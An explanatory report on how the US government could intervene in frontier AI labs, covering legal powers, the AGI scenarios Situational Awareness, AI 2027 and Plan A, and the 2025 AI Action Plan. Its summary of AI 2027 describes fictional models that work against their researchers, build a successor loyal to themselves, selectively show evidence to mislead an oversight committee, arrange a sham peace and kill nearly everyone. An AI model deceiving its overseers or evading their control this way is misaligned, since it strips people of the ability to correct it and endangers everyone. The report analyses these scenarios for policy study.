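# US Government Intervention in Frontier AI Labs: AGI Scenarios and the Record of 2025–2026

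## What are the frontier labs, and how can the US government intervene in them?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. In late 2026, the leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX, which began as xAI. Some forecasters expect the US government to take control of these companies as they approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. How far the government could go depends on which of the labs' assets are worth controlling and what legal powers presidents, agencies and Congress already have.

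### The companies

Which AI models count as "frontier" changes as the technology advances. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. Lawmakers need a test that companies can apply to themselves, so California's legislature set a numerical threshold. Its law SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including operations used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, so the legislature also told a state agency to reassess the definitions every year.

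Four companies release most of the models that matter: OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT series), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (whose current line is called Muse). *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from them between January and 18 November 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. The count gives an idea of the pace of releases but doesn't measure quality. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), from the technical blog TecAdmin, uses dates from the vendors' announcements and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships within ten days of each other in November.

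The fifth lab is Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the model Grok. It merged with his rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The lab may no longer belong at the frontier. Musk reportedly showed his engineers data that put them behind their competitors, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by IBTimes UK (2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*).

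### Weights and compute

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, adjusted step by step during training. They are stored as a very large file, terabytes in size for a frontier model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the file avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the plan for how the numbers fit together) and enough chips to run it. A skilled person might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

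Whoever holds the weights also decides what the model will refuse to do and who may use it. In November, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to TecAdmin, they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it largely to organizations that pass a verification program. With its own copy of the weights, a government could make these choices without asking Anthropic. Paying for access would not be enough, because customers of a closed model only send requests to the company's service.

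Compute means the chips and data-center capacity that companies use to train and run models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to control than data or software. Large clusters of chips draw so much power that they are hard to hide. A seller can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy a file. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. A few firms dominate the key steps of chip design and manufacture. A government that controls compute can therefore see who is building advanced AI and influence which systems get built.

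A lab need not own the compute it depends on. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, its competitor, for roughly $3.1 billion a month. Google also rents from SpaceX, under an agreement that either side may end on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. Pressure on a compute supplier can therefore affect the labs that rent from it. The number of chip suppliers has also grown. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Nvidia remains a major supplier, but Google now sells its own processors to outside customers, nearly 100 of them by November, and Microsoft has put its own chip into production. A government that wanted to steer AI through hardware would have to deal with all of these firms as well as the labs.

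Weights give control of a lab's existing model, but control of the next one depends on compute and know-how. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Employees carry much of the knowledge of these techniques in their heads, and they can resign. A government that seized a lab's files and data centers but lost its researchers would hold a model that soon fell behind. Control over compute may also become less effective. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, notes that countries could build their own chip industries and that dangerous work could need fewer chips as methods improve.

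### Six degrees of intervention

A government can intervene in a company by buying from it, persuading it, attaching conditions, giving it orders, owning it or running it. Each of these generally leaves the company less choice than the one before.

*Buying* makes the government a customer. An agency pays for staff chatbot accounts as it does for word-processing software, and the lab is free not to sell. *Persuading* means officials ask a lab for something it has no contractual or legal duty to provide. In July 2023, for example, the Biden White House got seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to promise to test the security of their models before release.

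When the government *attaches conditions*, it offers a company something it wants, such as money, a contract or a permit, in return for accepting certain terms. For example, chipmakers that take subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 have to agree to limits on expanding their production in China for ten years, but they can avoid those limits by refusing the money. When the government *orders* a company to do something, the company can't decline, though it can challenge the order in court. In August 2022, for example, the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its most advanced AI chips to China.

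*Owning* a company means that the government holds shares in it, whether or not it also manages the company. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the Treasury held about 61 percent of the new company but left its managers in charge of making cars. It sold its last shares in 2013. *Running* a company means that officials direct its operations, which they can do without the government owning it. President Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917, and a federal administration operated them until March 1920, while the shareholders kept their property and received compensation.

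The degrees are not ranked by how much they hurt a lab. Losing a large contract could hurt a lab far more than obeying an order about a single product, and a government with a few percent of the shares may have less influence than one that is the company's biggest customer. Officials can also use several degrees at once. A request is less voluntary when it comes from someone who can cancel a contract or soon issue an order.

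### Statutes, executive orders and promises

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over the president's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It can impose duties on private companies and penalties for violating them, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

An executive order is a presidential instruction that binds federal agencies. It can bind a private company only through a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Lawyers still use the rule of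 thumb from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, that a president's power is strongest when acting with Congress's authorization and weakest when acting against its will. Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, issued in October 2023, on his first day back in office.

Even so, a president can do a good deal without a new law, mostly because earlier Congresses gave presidents broad powers. The president can steer what agencies buy and on what terms, within procurement law. Older statutes, of which the Defense Production Act of 1950 is the best known, cover emergencies, exports and industrial production. A president can direct agencies to use them in ways their drafters never had in mind, subject to the courts. But a president acting alone cannot spend money that Congress has not provided, or create a general licensing system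 for AI models where no statute allows one. The Fifth Amendment limits both the president and Congress by requiring the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise, and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. Regulators may sometimes treat a broken promise to consumers as deception, but that remedy is uncertain. In SB 53, California's legislature noted that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough. The law therefore requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and, according to the text in AGORA, forbids materially false statements about that compliance. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Violations can bring civil penalties. The companies still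 decide much of what their frameworks contain, but they can no longer choose to go without one.

### The federal bodies

Seven federal bodies repeatedly deal with the labs. Their powers differ greatly, and the body that knows the most about a model often lacks the power to act on what it knows.

| Body | Power over a lab |
|---|---|
| White House | The president directs the agencies and issues executive orders, but needs a legal basis to command a company. |
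| Commerce Department | It administers export controls, which can restrict who receives a technology, including foreign nationals inside the United States. |
| CAISI (Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | This Commerce unit tests frontier models by agreement with their developers; it has no general power to block a release. |
| Pentagon | The defense department, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys AI, sets contract terms and can exclude a supplier from certain systems. |
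| NSA (National Security Agency) | This Pentagon intelligence agency brings expertise in cyber operations and sets security rules for classified government systems; it does not regulate private labs. |
| Congress | It passes statutes, provides money and can summon executives and demand documents. |
| Courts | Judges can suspend or strike down government action against a lab, but only once someone sues. |

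Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

### The political calendar

Trump succeeded Biden on 20 January 2025, and his Republican Party controlled both chambers of Congress for the next two years. It lost both in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?* (2026). They had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats by 24 November, with three races still open, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

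Republicans control Congress until the new one convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then choose which bills reach the floor and which investigations begin, and they can subpoena the labs, or the officials who deal with them, without the president's signature. Most Senate bills, however, need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, the minority's means of blocking a vote. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) points out that Democrats will need at least four Republicans to reach that number. The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, said they would discuss whether to change or abolish the 60-vote rule. Even if they did, Trump could still veto bills. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives,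 so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to pass an AI statute that he opposed.

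## What do AGI scenarios say Washington will do, and why?

The two best-known predictions that Washington will take control of the labs come from former OpenAI employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, forecasts a government AGI program that absorbs the leading companies. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story in which officials gain control of one fictional lab, mostly by adding terms to a Pentagon contract. Both works start from the premise that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they will speed up the development of their own successors, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will follow about a year later.

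### The Project

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AGI would arrive by 2027. He expected companies to run millions of copies as researchers and make a decade of progress in a year or less. He thought the first country to build superintelligence could then have a military advantage as lopsided as the US-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991. He therefore classed superintelligence with weapons rather than consumer technology, and found it absurd that a government would let a San Francisco startup build it unsupervised.

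He argues against private control first because the head of a company with superintelligence could command more force than the US military, without anything like the courts, elections and chain of command that restrain a general. A company also struggles to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, because it can't grant security clearances or threaten leakers with prison. During the months of very fast progress, somebody would have to decide within weeks whether ambiguous test results justify stopping. He wants that person to hold public authority and to have a large enough lead over China to give up some of it for the sake of caution. He also argues that only a government can bargain with other governments over who may build such systems.

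Aschenbrenner calls the resulting program "The Project". He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, as AI's abilities became hard to deny, and some form of government program to exist by 2027 or 2028. His model for this change is COVID-19, which most officials ignored in February 2020 but soon responded to by shutting down the country and spending trillions of dollars.

He is much vaguer about the law. In his account, the government could form a joint venture with the labs and the big cloud companies, perhaps through defense contracts, without literally nationalizing the labs. The relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Lockheed Martin. The labs would agree to merge more or less voluntarily, much as they accepted the White House's safety commitments in 2023. Congress would supply the money and some of the oversight, and a few hundred researchers would move to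 a secure site. He doesn't work through what would happen if a lab refused.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction, but he also argues at length that what he predicts should happen, and other writers treat his essays as a plan. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026), a list of research ideas by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, links to *Situational Awareness* as one of many existing proposals for getting through a period of explosive AI progress. Larsen complains that nobody has worked through these proposals in concrete detail, which makes difficulties and contradictions easy to miss. One example is the question of what happens when a lab refuses.

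### A contract that keeps growing

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American lab is ahead. OpenBrain's US competitors are three to nine months behind, and its main Chinese rival is the fictional DeepCent. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-played simulations, and on comments from more than 100 people.

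The government starts out as a customer. Late in 2026 the Defense Department quietly begins to buy more from OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, although its own procurement process slows it down. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland specify an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that avoids most procurement rules, with a high priority rating. They add that they aren't at all confident about this choice and made it to be concrete. Officials get most of their later control by amending this contract.

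In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house and tells very few people what it can do, 200 employees and 50 officials according to the notes. None of the officials are from Congress. Fifteen are from the White House, ten each from the defense department, the energy department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five from the AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI.

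OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Pentagon in February, partly out of self-interest. Only the executive branch could still stop the company, and it might be displeased to find out about the model some other way. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and a cabinet member brings up nationalization. A staffer writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. The President's tech industry advisers tell him that a takeover would ruin what he wants to control, and he settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's contract.

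These measures come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing Agent-2's weights. The spies use an insider's credentials to copy the file in pieces from about 25 servers, each leaking around 4 percent of it, and the active part of the theft takes less than two hours. The White House responds by tightening its control over OpenBrain and adding military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. The President also authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage.

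By May the President has seen an early version of the next model, Agent-3. The contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners and people with suspect political views. It also removes people sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. One spy still keeps his job. Some of these rules also apply to the trailing labs. Britain's AI Security Institute learns nothing, because OpenBrain had promised to share models before deployment but counts only external release as deployment.

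In July, the trailing labs ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support. The White House becomes much more forceful in August, when it realizes that AIs now do most AI research. It tightens export controls on chips, orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections, and wiretaps the company's employees. The wiretaps catch the last spy, but the scenario gives no legal basis for them.

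Officials also draw up plans that they don't yet use. One is to take the trailing companies' data centers under the Defense Production Act (DPA) and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, against 10 percent for DeepCent. According to the notes, this would be a legal and political nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted, but the government might win their cooperation by including them. The Pentagon plans physical attacks on Chinese data centers, and a much smaller group works on what to do if an AI escapes human control. Diplomats outline an arms control treaty, but few people in the government want one.

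In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times in October. The public is furious, foreign leaders demand a pause, and Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers. By this point the White House is worried that the AI has goals of its own, that a private company has too much power, and that people are losing their jobs. It amends the contract again, this time to create an Oversight Committee on which several government employees sit alongside OpenBrain's leaders. It considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest.

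### Two endings, each decided by six votes to four

The story splits over whether to keep using Agent-4 internally. The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use, while others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs but don't fix the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. Agent-5 understands office politics better than any human and shows the committee only evidence that will increase the committee's trust in it. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President not to stop while he is winning. Cabinet members, military leaders and senior members of Congress soon consult Agent-5 for hours a day. In 2029 the American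 and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In this ending, the government has more formal control over AI than the US government has ever had over a software company, but that control is useless because the officials on the committee rely on the AI for what they know about it. Aschenbrenner's argument that public authority is safer than private authority assumes that the people in charge can get reliable information about the AI they oversee.

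In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch copies of Agent-4 contradicting each other. The company shuts the model down and replaces it with a weaker one whose reasoning people can read. That narrows OpenBrain's lead, and in November 2027 the President looks for a way to protect it. He negotiates with the other American labs, then uses the DPA to close the AGI projects of the five biggest trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, as in the August plan. The United States has about 70 percent, but the remaining 20 percent stays out of the deal because it is too scattered, too important for other uses or too hard to secure.

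Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "soft nationalization", and it works only because the companies consent. Their leaders accept nominal payments for the computing power and don't sue. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain, and the enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve changes to the document that sets out how the AIs should behave. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the models, so that nobody can secretly use a superintelligent adviser to plot against the rest.

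The committee survives, and the result is a treaty with China and a prosperous but not very democratic world under obvious American leadership. During the 2028 campaign, the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and wins the election. The committee keeps the election fair by giving both parties the same access to its AI, partly out of principle and partly because its members fear being exposed if they don't.

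AI 2027 is meant as a forecast rather than a recommendation. Its authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They prefer the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but they reject many of the other choices in both endings. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend existing trends in computing power and test scores, and they describe the events of 2027 as much more speculative. Nearly everything the government does, apart from the first defense contracts, is in the more speculative part.

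### A president with a plan

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published their own recommendation, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. They present its "Plan A" as what should happen and say they aren't predicting it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. The Japanese technology publication ITmedia dates the agreement to 2029 in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* (2026). Companies pause developing new models while people keep using existing ones, and by 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages further development.

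*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the text of Plan A, describes a scenario in which new models have frightened the US government several times, but it fears that China will overtake it if it slows down alone. The president therefore proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it has the same fears and because it is losing, so it would be better off with an enforced tie.

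The United States and China can check each other's compliance, so neither has to trust the other. Few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments order those companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors check that they comply. Officials trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centers use, which the authors estimate would find 98.5 percent of them. The chips go into licensed data centers that the other side may audit. China could still secretly train a dangerous model on the missing 1.5 percent, but the authors calculate that it would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage that way.

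That calculation is one reason the plan has a deadline. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous models on hardware too small to find. Agreements between rivals also tend to break down. Alexander cites the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Plan A's governments therefore let AI advance under a rising limit until it matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They hold it there while the AIs help work out how to make stronger systems safe.

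The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, keeps the labs separate, whereas *AI 2027* merges them. Anthropic, OpenAI and their Chinese counterparts go on training and selling models, but inside monitored data centers and below the common limit. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The Supreme Court recognized in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so if a president forced the labs to publish theirs, the government might owe them a great deal of money.

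If the agreement with China were a treaty, it would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The president could instead sign an executive agreement without the Senate's consent, but the next president could easily abandon it, as happened with the Iran deal.

### From alarm to control

In *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and Plan A, Washington comes to act in much the same way. A new model does something frightening, or a foreign power steals one. Senior officials realize they have underestimated AI, and they take more control over whoever is building it. In *Situational Awareness*, this happens in one large awakening. In *AI 2027*, it happens in several steps: the demonstration and theft of Agent-2 lead to new security staff and clearances, the speed of research in August 2027 leads to wiretaps and emergency plans, and the leaked memo leads to the committee. Plan A begins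 after repeated scares.

The government's response depends on more than the size of the danger. When China steals Agent-2, a model that can greatly speed up its research, the White House responds with guards and extra contract terms. The most intrusive step before the vote comes after a newspaper article reveals the new models to the public and Congress, though the President and his advisers have known about them for months. If Washington works this way, journalists and employees who leak to them may affect the timing of government control as much as the technology does.

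*AI 2027* relies on several assumptions, including that a single lab is clearly ahead. Officials have one contract to amend and one set of executives to deal with, and they know which company should receive everyone else's chips. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project published a variant in which three American labs are nearly level. The President would then have to pick a winner, and two companies with nearly equal claims would have to accept the choice. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the trailing labs give in because they are losing anyway and get seats on the committee. A lab that expects to take the lead next month has much less reason to settle for a seat and more reason to go to court.

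The case for continuing also depends on a small gap with China. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind when the committee votes, and nearly everyone who wants to continue cites this. If the gap were two years, the committee could stop for six months at little risk, and if there were no gap, there would be no lead to protect. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large enough lead to be cautious, but in *AI 2027* it never has one for long.

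Another assumption is that the executive branch can act quickly and as a unit. Cabinet members in *AI 2027* disagree, but the President decides and the agencies carry out his decisions within weeks. No agency sues or undermines another, and no official leaves in the middle of a crisis to work for a lab. The government can still choose badly, as it does in the race ending. Alexander writes that the America of Plan A makes only good choices, while other countries behave realistically. That assumption is a reasonable way to find out whether a good policy exists, but it can't show how likely the government is to adopt one.

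Congress and the courts hardly matter in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note that this is because both are too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president. The secrecy around Agent-2 makes this plausible for a few months, since a judge can't rule on a program that nobody knows about. It is harder to believe after October 2027, when Congress is issuing subpoenas and the public is arguing about OpenBrain. The slowdown ending avoids the courts by assuming that everyone with standing to sue agrees not to. But shareholders, cloud customers and laid-off employees could also sue, and the chief executives can't waive their claims. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved, if only because The Project would cost trillions of dollars.

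The most important assumption may be that the companies consent. OpenBrain accepts every change to its contract because it wants the White House's goodwill, which according to the notes could bring it help with security, less red tape, preemption of state laws and perhaps action against its competitors. Readers can therefore learn little from the scenario about a lab that refuses the government's terms.

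### How the predictions have held up

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 part of *AI 2027*. It found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65 percent of the scenario's speed and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. These results are little evidence about the scenario's political predictions, because in the 2025 chapters the only contact between OpenBrain and Washington is the company's assurance that its model will refuse malicious requests. The first prediction that can test the scenario's account of government involvement is the growth in defense contracts at the end of 2026.

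Alexander is more generous on Astral Codex Ten, where he credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026 and "something like the fight over Fable" (Anthropic's model). The first credit is fair, but the second is a stretch, because the government in the scenario's version of 2026 restricts no American model and merely buys from OpenBrain. He may mean that the scenario predicted the general kind of conflict, in which officials discover that a lab has something they consider a matter of national security.

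The forecast dates have also moved later. The race ending of *AI 2027* puts superintelligence in December 2027. When the scenario was published, the accompanying forecast had 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with median estimates somewhat later. A July 2025 update delayed a key milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, by a year and a half. A year after that, *Plan A* put superintelligence in 2030 if governments did nothing. The delay matters politically because one administration handles the whole crisis in *AI 2027*, and its Vice President campaigns on the results. President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so if the later date is right, his successor may make the most important decisions, with different advisers and a different relationship with the labs.

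Critics of these scenarios' politics have mostly doubted that the government would take control of the labs all at once. In an August 2024 article on "soft nationalization", Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the think tank Convergence Analysis responded to talk of a new Manhattan Project. They argued that merging the frontier labs into one government program was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons: the industry has too much private money and too many people in it, and the rest of the economy depends on it. They expected officials to gain influence gradually, using different powers as new security concerns arose. *AI 2027* is closer to this view than *Situational Awareness* is, at least until the President in the story shuts down five companies' AGI projects in a month.

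Plan A raises the opposite doubt, that Washington would never manage anything so coherent. Alexander shares this doubt. He thinks even a nimble and competent government would struggle to respond to an uncontrolled intelligence explosion within a year or two, and he doesn't consider the current one nimble or competent. Plan A answers that trustworthy AI forecasters could create the political will by showing voters and politicians where each policy leads. This may help explain how the reforms of the 2030s pass, but it doesn't explain the first step, because the president has to make the offer to China before those forecasters have proved themselves. Alexander's other answer comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that governments in a crisis reach for whatever plausible plan is available, so somebody should have one ready.

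Other objections are about the plan's goal. Semafor reported in 2026 that people who want faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, which removes the reason for a pause. Kokotajlo told the outlet that his group isn't against growth and that the benefits of AI depend on avoiding its risks. A friendlier review, Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), calls the plan basically an arms control deal, an old and simple idea whose details the group has tried to work out.

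Vice President JD Vance, one of the people who would have to act on these ideas, has read *AI 2027*, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a post introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted when it interviewed Kokotajlo about Plan A that he had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

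## What did America's AI Action Plan ask of frontier developers?

The Trump administration started by removing rules, whereas officials in *AI 2027* gain control of a lab by adding terms to its contract. On 23 January 2025, three days after his inauguration, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan, but gave no instructions to AI companies. The advisers also had to review all agency actions taken under the Biden order that Trump had just revoked, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

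The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. These contain 30 objectives, each with a short explanation and a list of recommended actions, most of which name a lead agency. Dean Ball, then an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), wrote most of the plan. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from shortly after he left the government, he called it a "should" document with no "shalls". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

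### What the plan means for a frontier lab

The table lists the items that bear most directly on companies that train frontier models or supply their computing power.

| Subject | Who must act | The company's part |
|---|---|---|
| National-security testing | CAISI, with agencies that have weapons and cyber expertise | Lets CAISI test its models, if it agrees to |
| Interpretability and control | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), CAISI and the National Science Foundation | No duty |
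| Biosecurity | Agencies that fund research, and OSTP | No duty as an AI developer |
| Open-weight models | Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation | Decides for itself whether to release weights |
| Protection against theft | Pentagon, homeland security department, CAISI and intelligence agencies | Cooperates if it wants to |
| Incident response | Commerce Department, homeland security department and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Helps to write standards; no duty to report incidents |
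| Political neutrality of models | Officials who write procurement rules | Meets the terms if it wants federal contracts |
| Computing power in an emergency | Pentagon | Cloud and data-center companies promise priority access by agreement |

The testing item matters most to the labs. CAISI is to check whether frontier models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House reasons that American labs are ahead, so the dangers in their models preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI does this testing "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the plan has no provision for a lab that declines or a model that does badly. The law firm Steptoe noted that CAISI can't issue regulations, but its findings could lead to them later. The White House leaves room for this by recommending that regulators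 explore, over time, how to use evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes models hard to trust in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The plan calls for DARPA to run a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack, and for academics to look for flaws in AI systems at a hackathon. Meanwhile, labs may keep releasing models that nobody fully understands.

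Biosecurity is the one area of AI risk where the White House explicitly wants enforcement instead of voluntary promises. Institutions that take federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Someone who gets a model's help to design a pathogen still has to obtain the genetic material, so screening could stop them. The rule would bind the biologists who buy the material, and would affect a model's developer only if the developer took federal research money.

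The White House favors open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because startups and researchers can use them freely and because American ones might become world standards. Its plan still calls the decision whether to release weights "fundamentally up to the developer". A lab that publishes its weights can't later withdraw the model or control which requests the model refuses, but the plan doesn't require the lab to test the model before release.

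Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security is to set up a center for sharing information about AI security threats, and CISA is to revise its instructions for responding to cyberattacks. Neither measure requires a lab to tell the government when one of its models has done something dangerous. California imposed such a requirement in SB 53, two months after the plan came out.

Only the procurement item sets terms for the models themselves. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Trump put it into effect the same day with an executive order on "woke" AI. A developer that doesn't want federal customers can ignore these terms.

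### Why the duties fall on agencies

The White House argues publicly that the United States is in a race, that private companies will win it, and that regulation would slow them down. The plan's introduction quotes Vice President Vance, who had told a Paris summit that onerous rules would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyze a promising technology. Officials therefore looked for ways to help developers, such as opening federal land to data centers and reviewing past Federal Trade Commission cases for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

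In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast recorded about 11 months after the plan came out, Ball said the plan was relatively silent on AI governance for two other reasons. One was political, since few people in the administration were open to the subject at the time. The other was legal. He thought rules for developers should ideally come from Congress, and the plan was supposed to contain only what the executive branch could do without new laws. His office also had no budget and no power to command other agencies. He sent each agency the recommendations that concerned it and spent more than two months persuading its leaders to accept them.

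The legal reason explains only part of the gap. Biden's order had used an existing statute to make the largest developers report their safety tests, so an executive-only plan could have included some duties. The administration could also have asked Congress for more duties. It sent Congress a framework for AI legislation in March 2026, but the requests listed in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) cover matters such as child protection, censorship, the workforce and overriding some state laws, and none would impose safety duties on frontier developers.

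The White House received a little over 10,000 public comments before it wrote the plan. According to The Conference Board, a business research group, some firms wanted the government to treat frontier models as "critical national assets". They asked for more money for national-security testing, formal channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies, and better protection against model theft. Others preferred voluntary standards. The plan includes much of the testing and cooperation the first group wanted, but makes it voluntary, as the second group preferred.

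### Reception

Ball expected critics to call the plan reckless, and its mostly friendly reception surprised him. Technology companies praised it, and so did several people who work on AI risk. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) listed the evaluation of frontier models first and also welcomed the items on interpretability and lab security. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, published similar comments from its researchers. People who work on AI risk had reason to be relieved, because an administration that talked mostly about removing barriers had kept the government's testing unit and given it more to do. But Bullock added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

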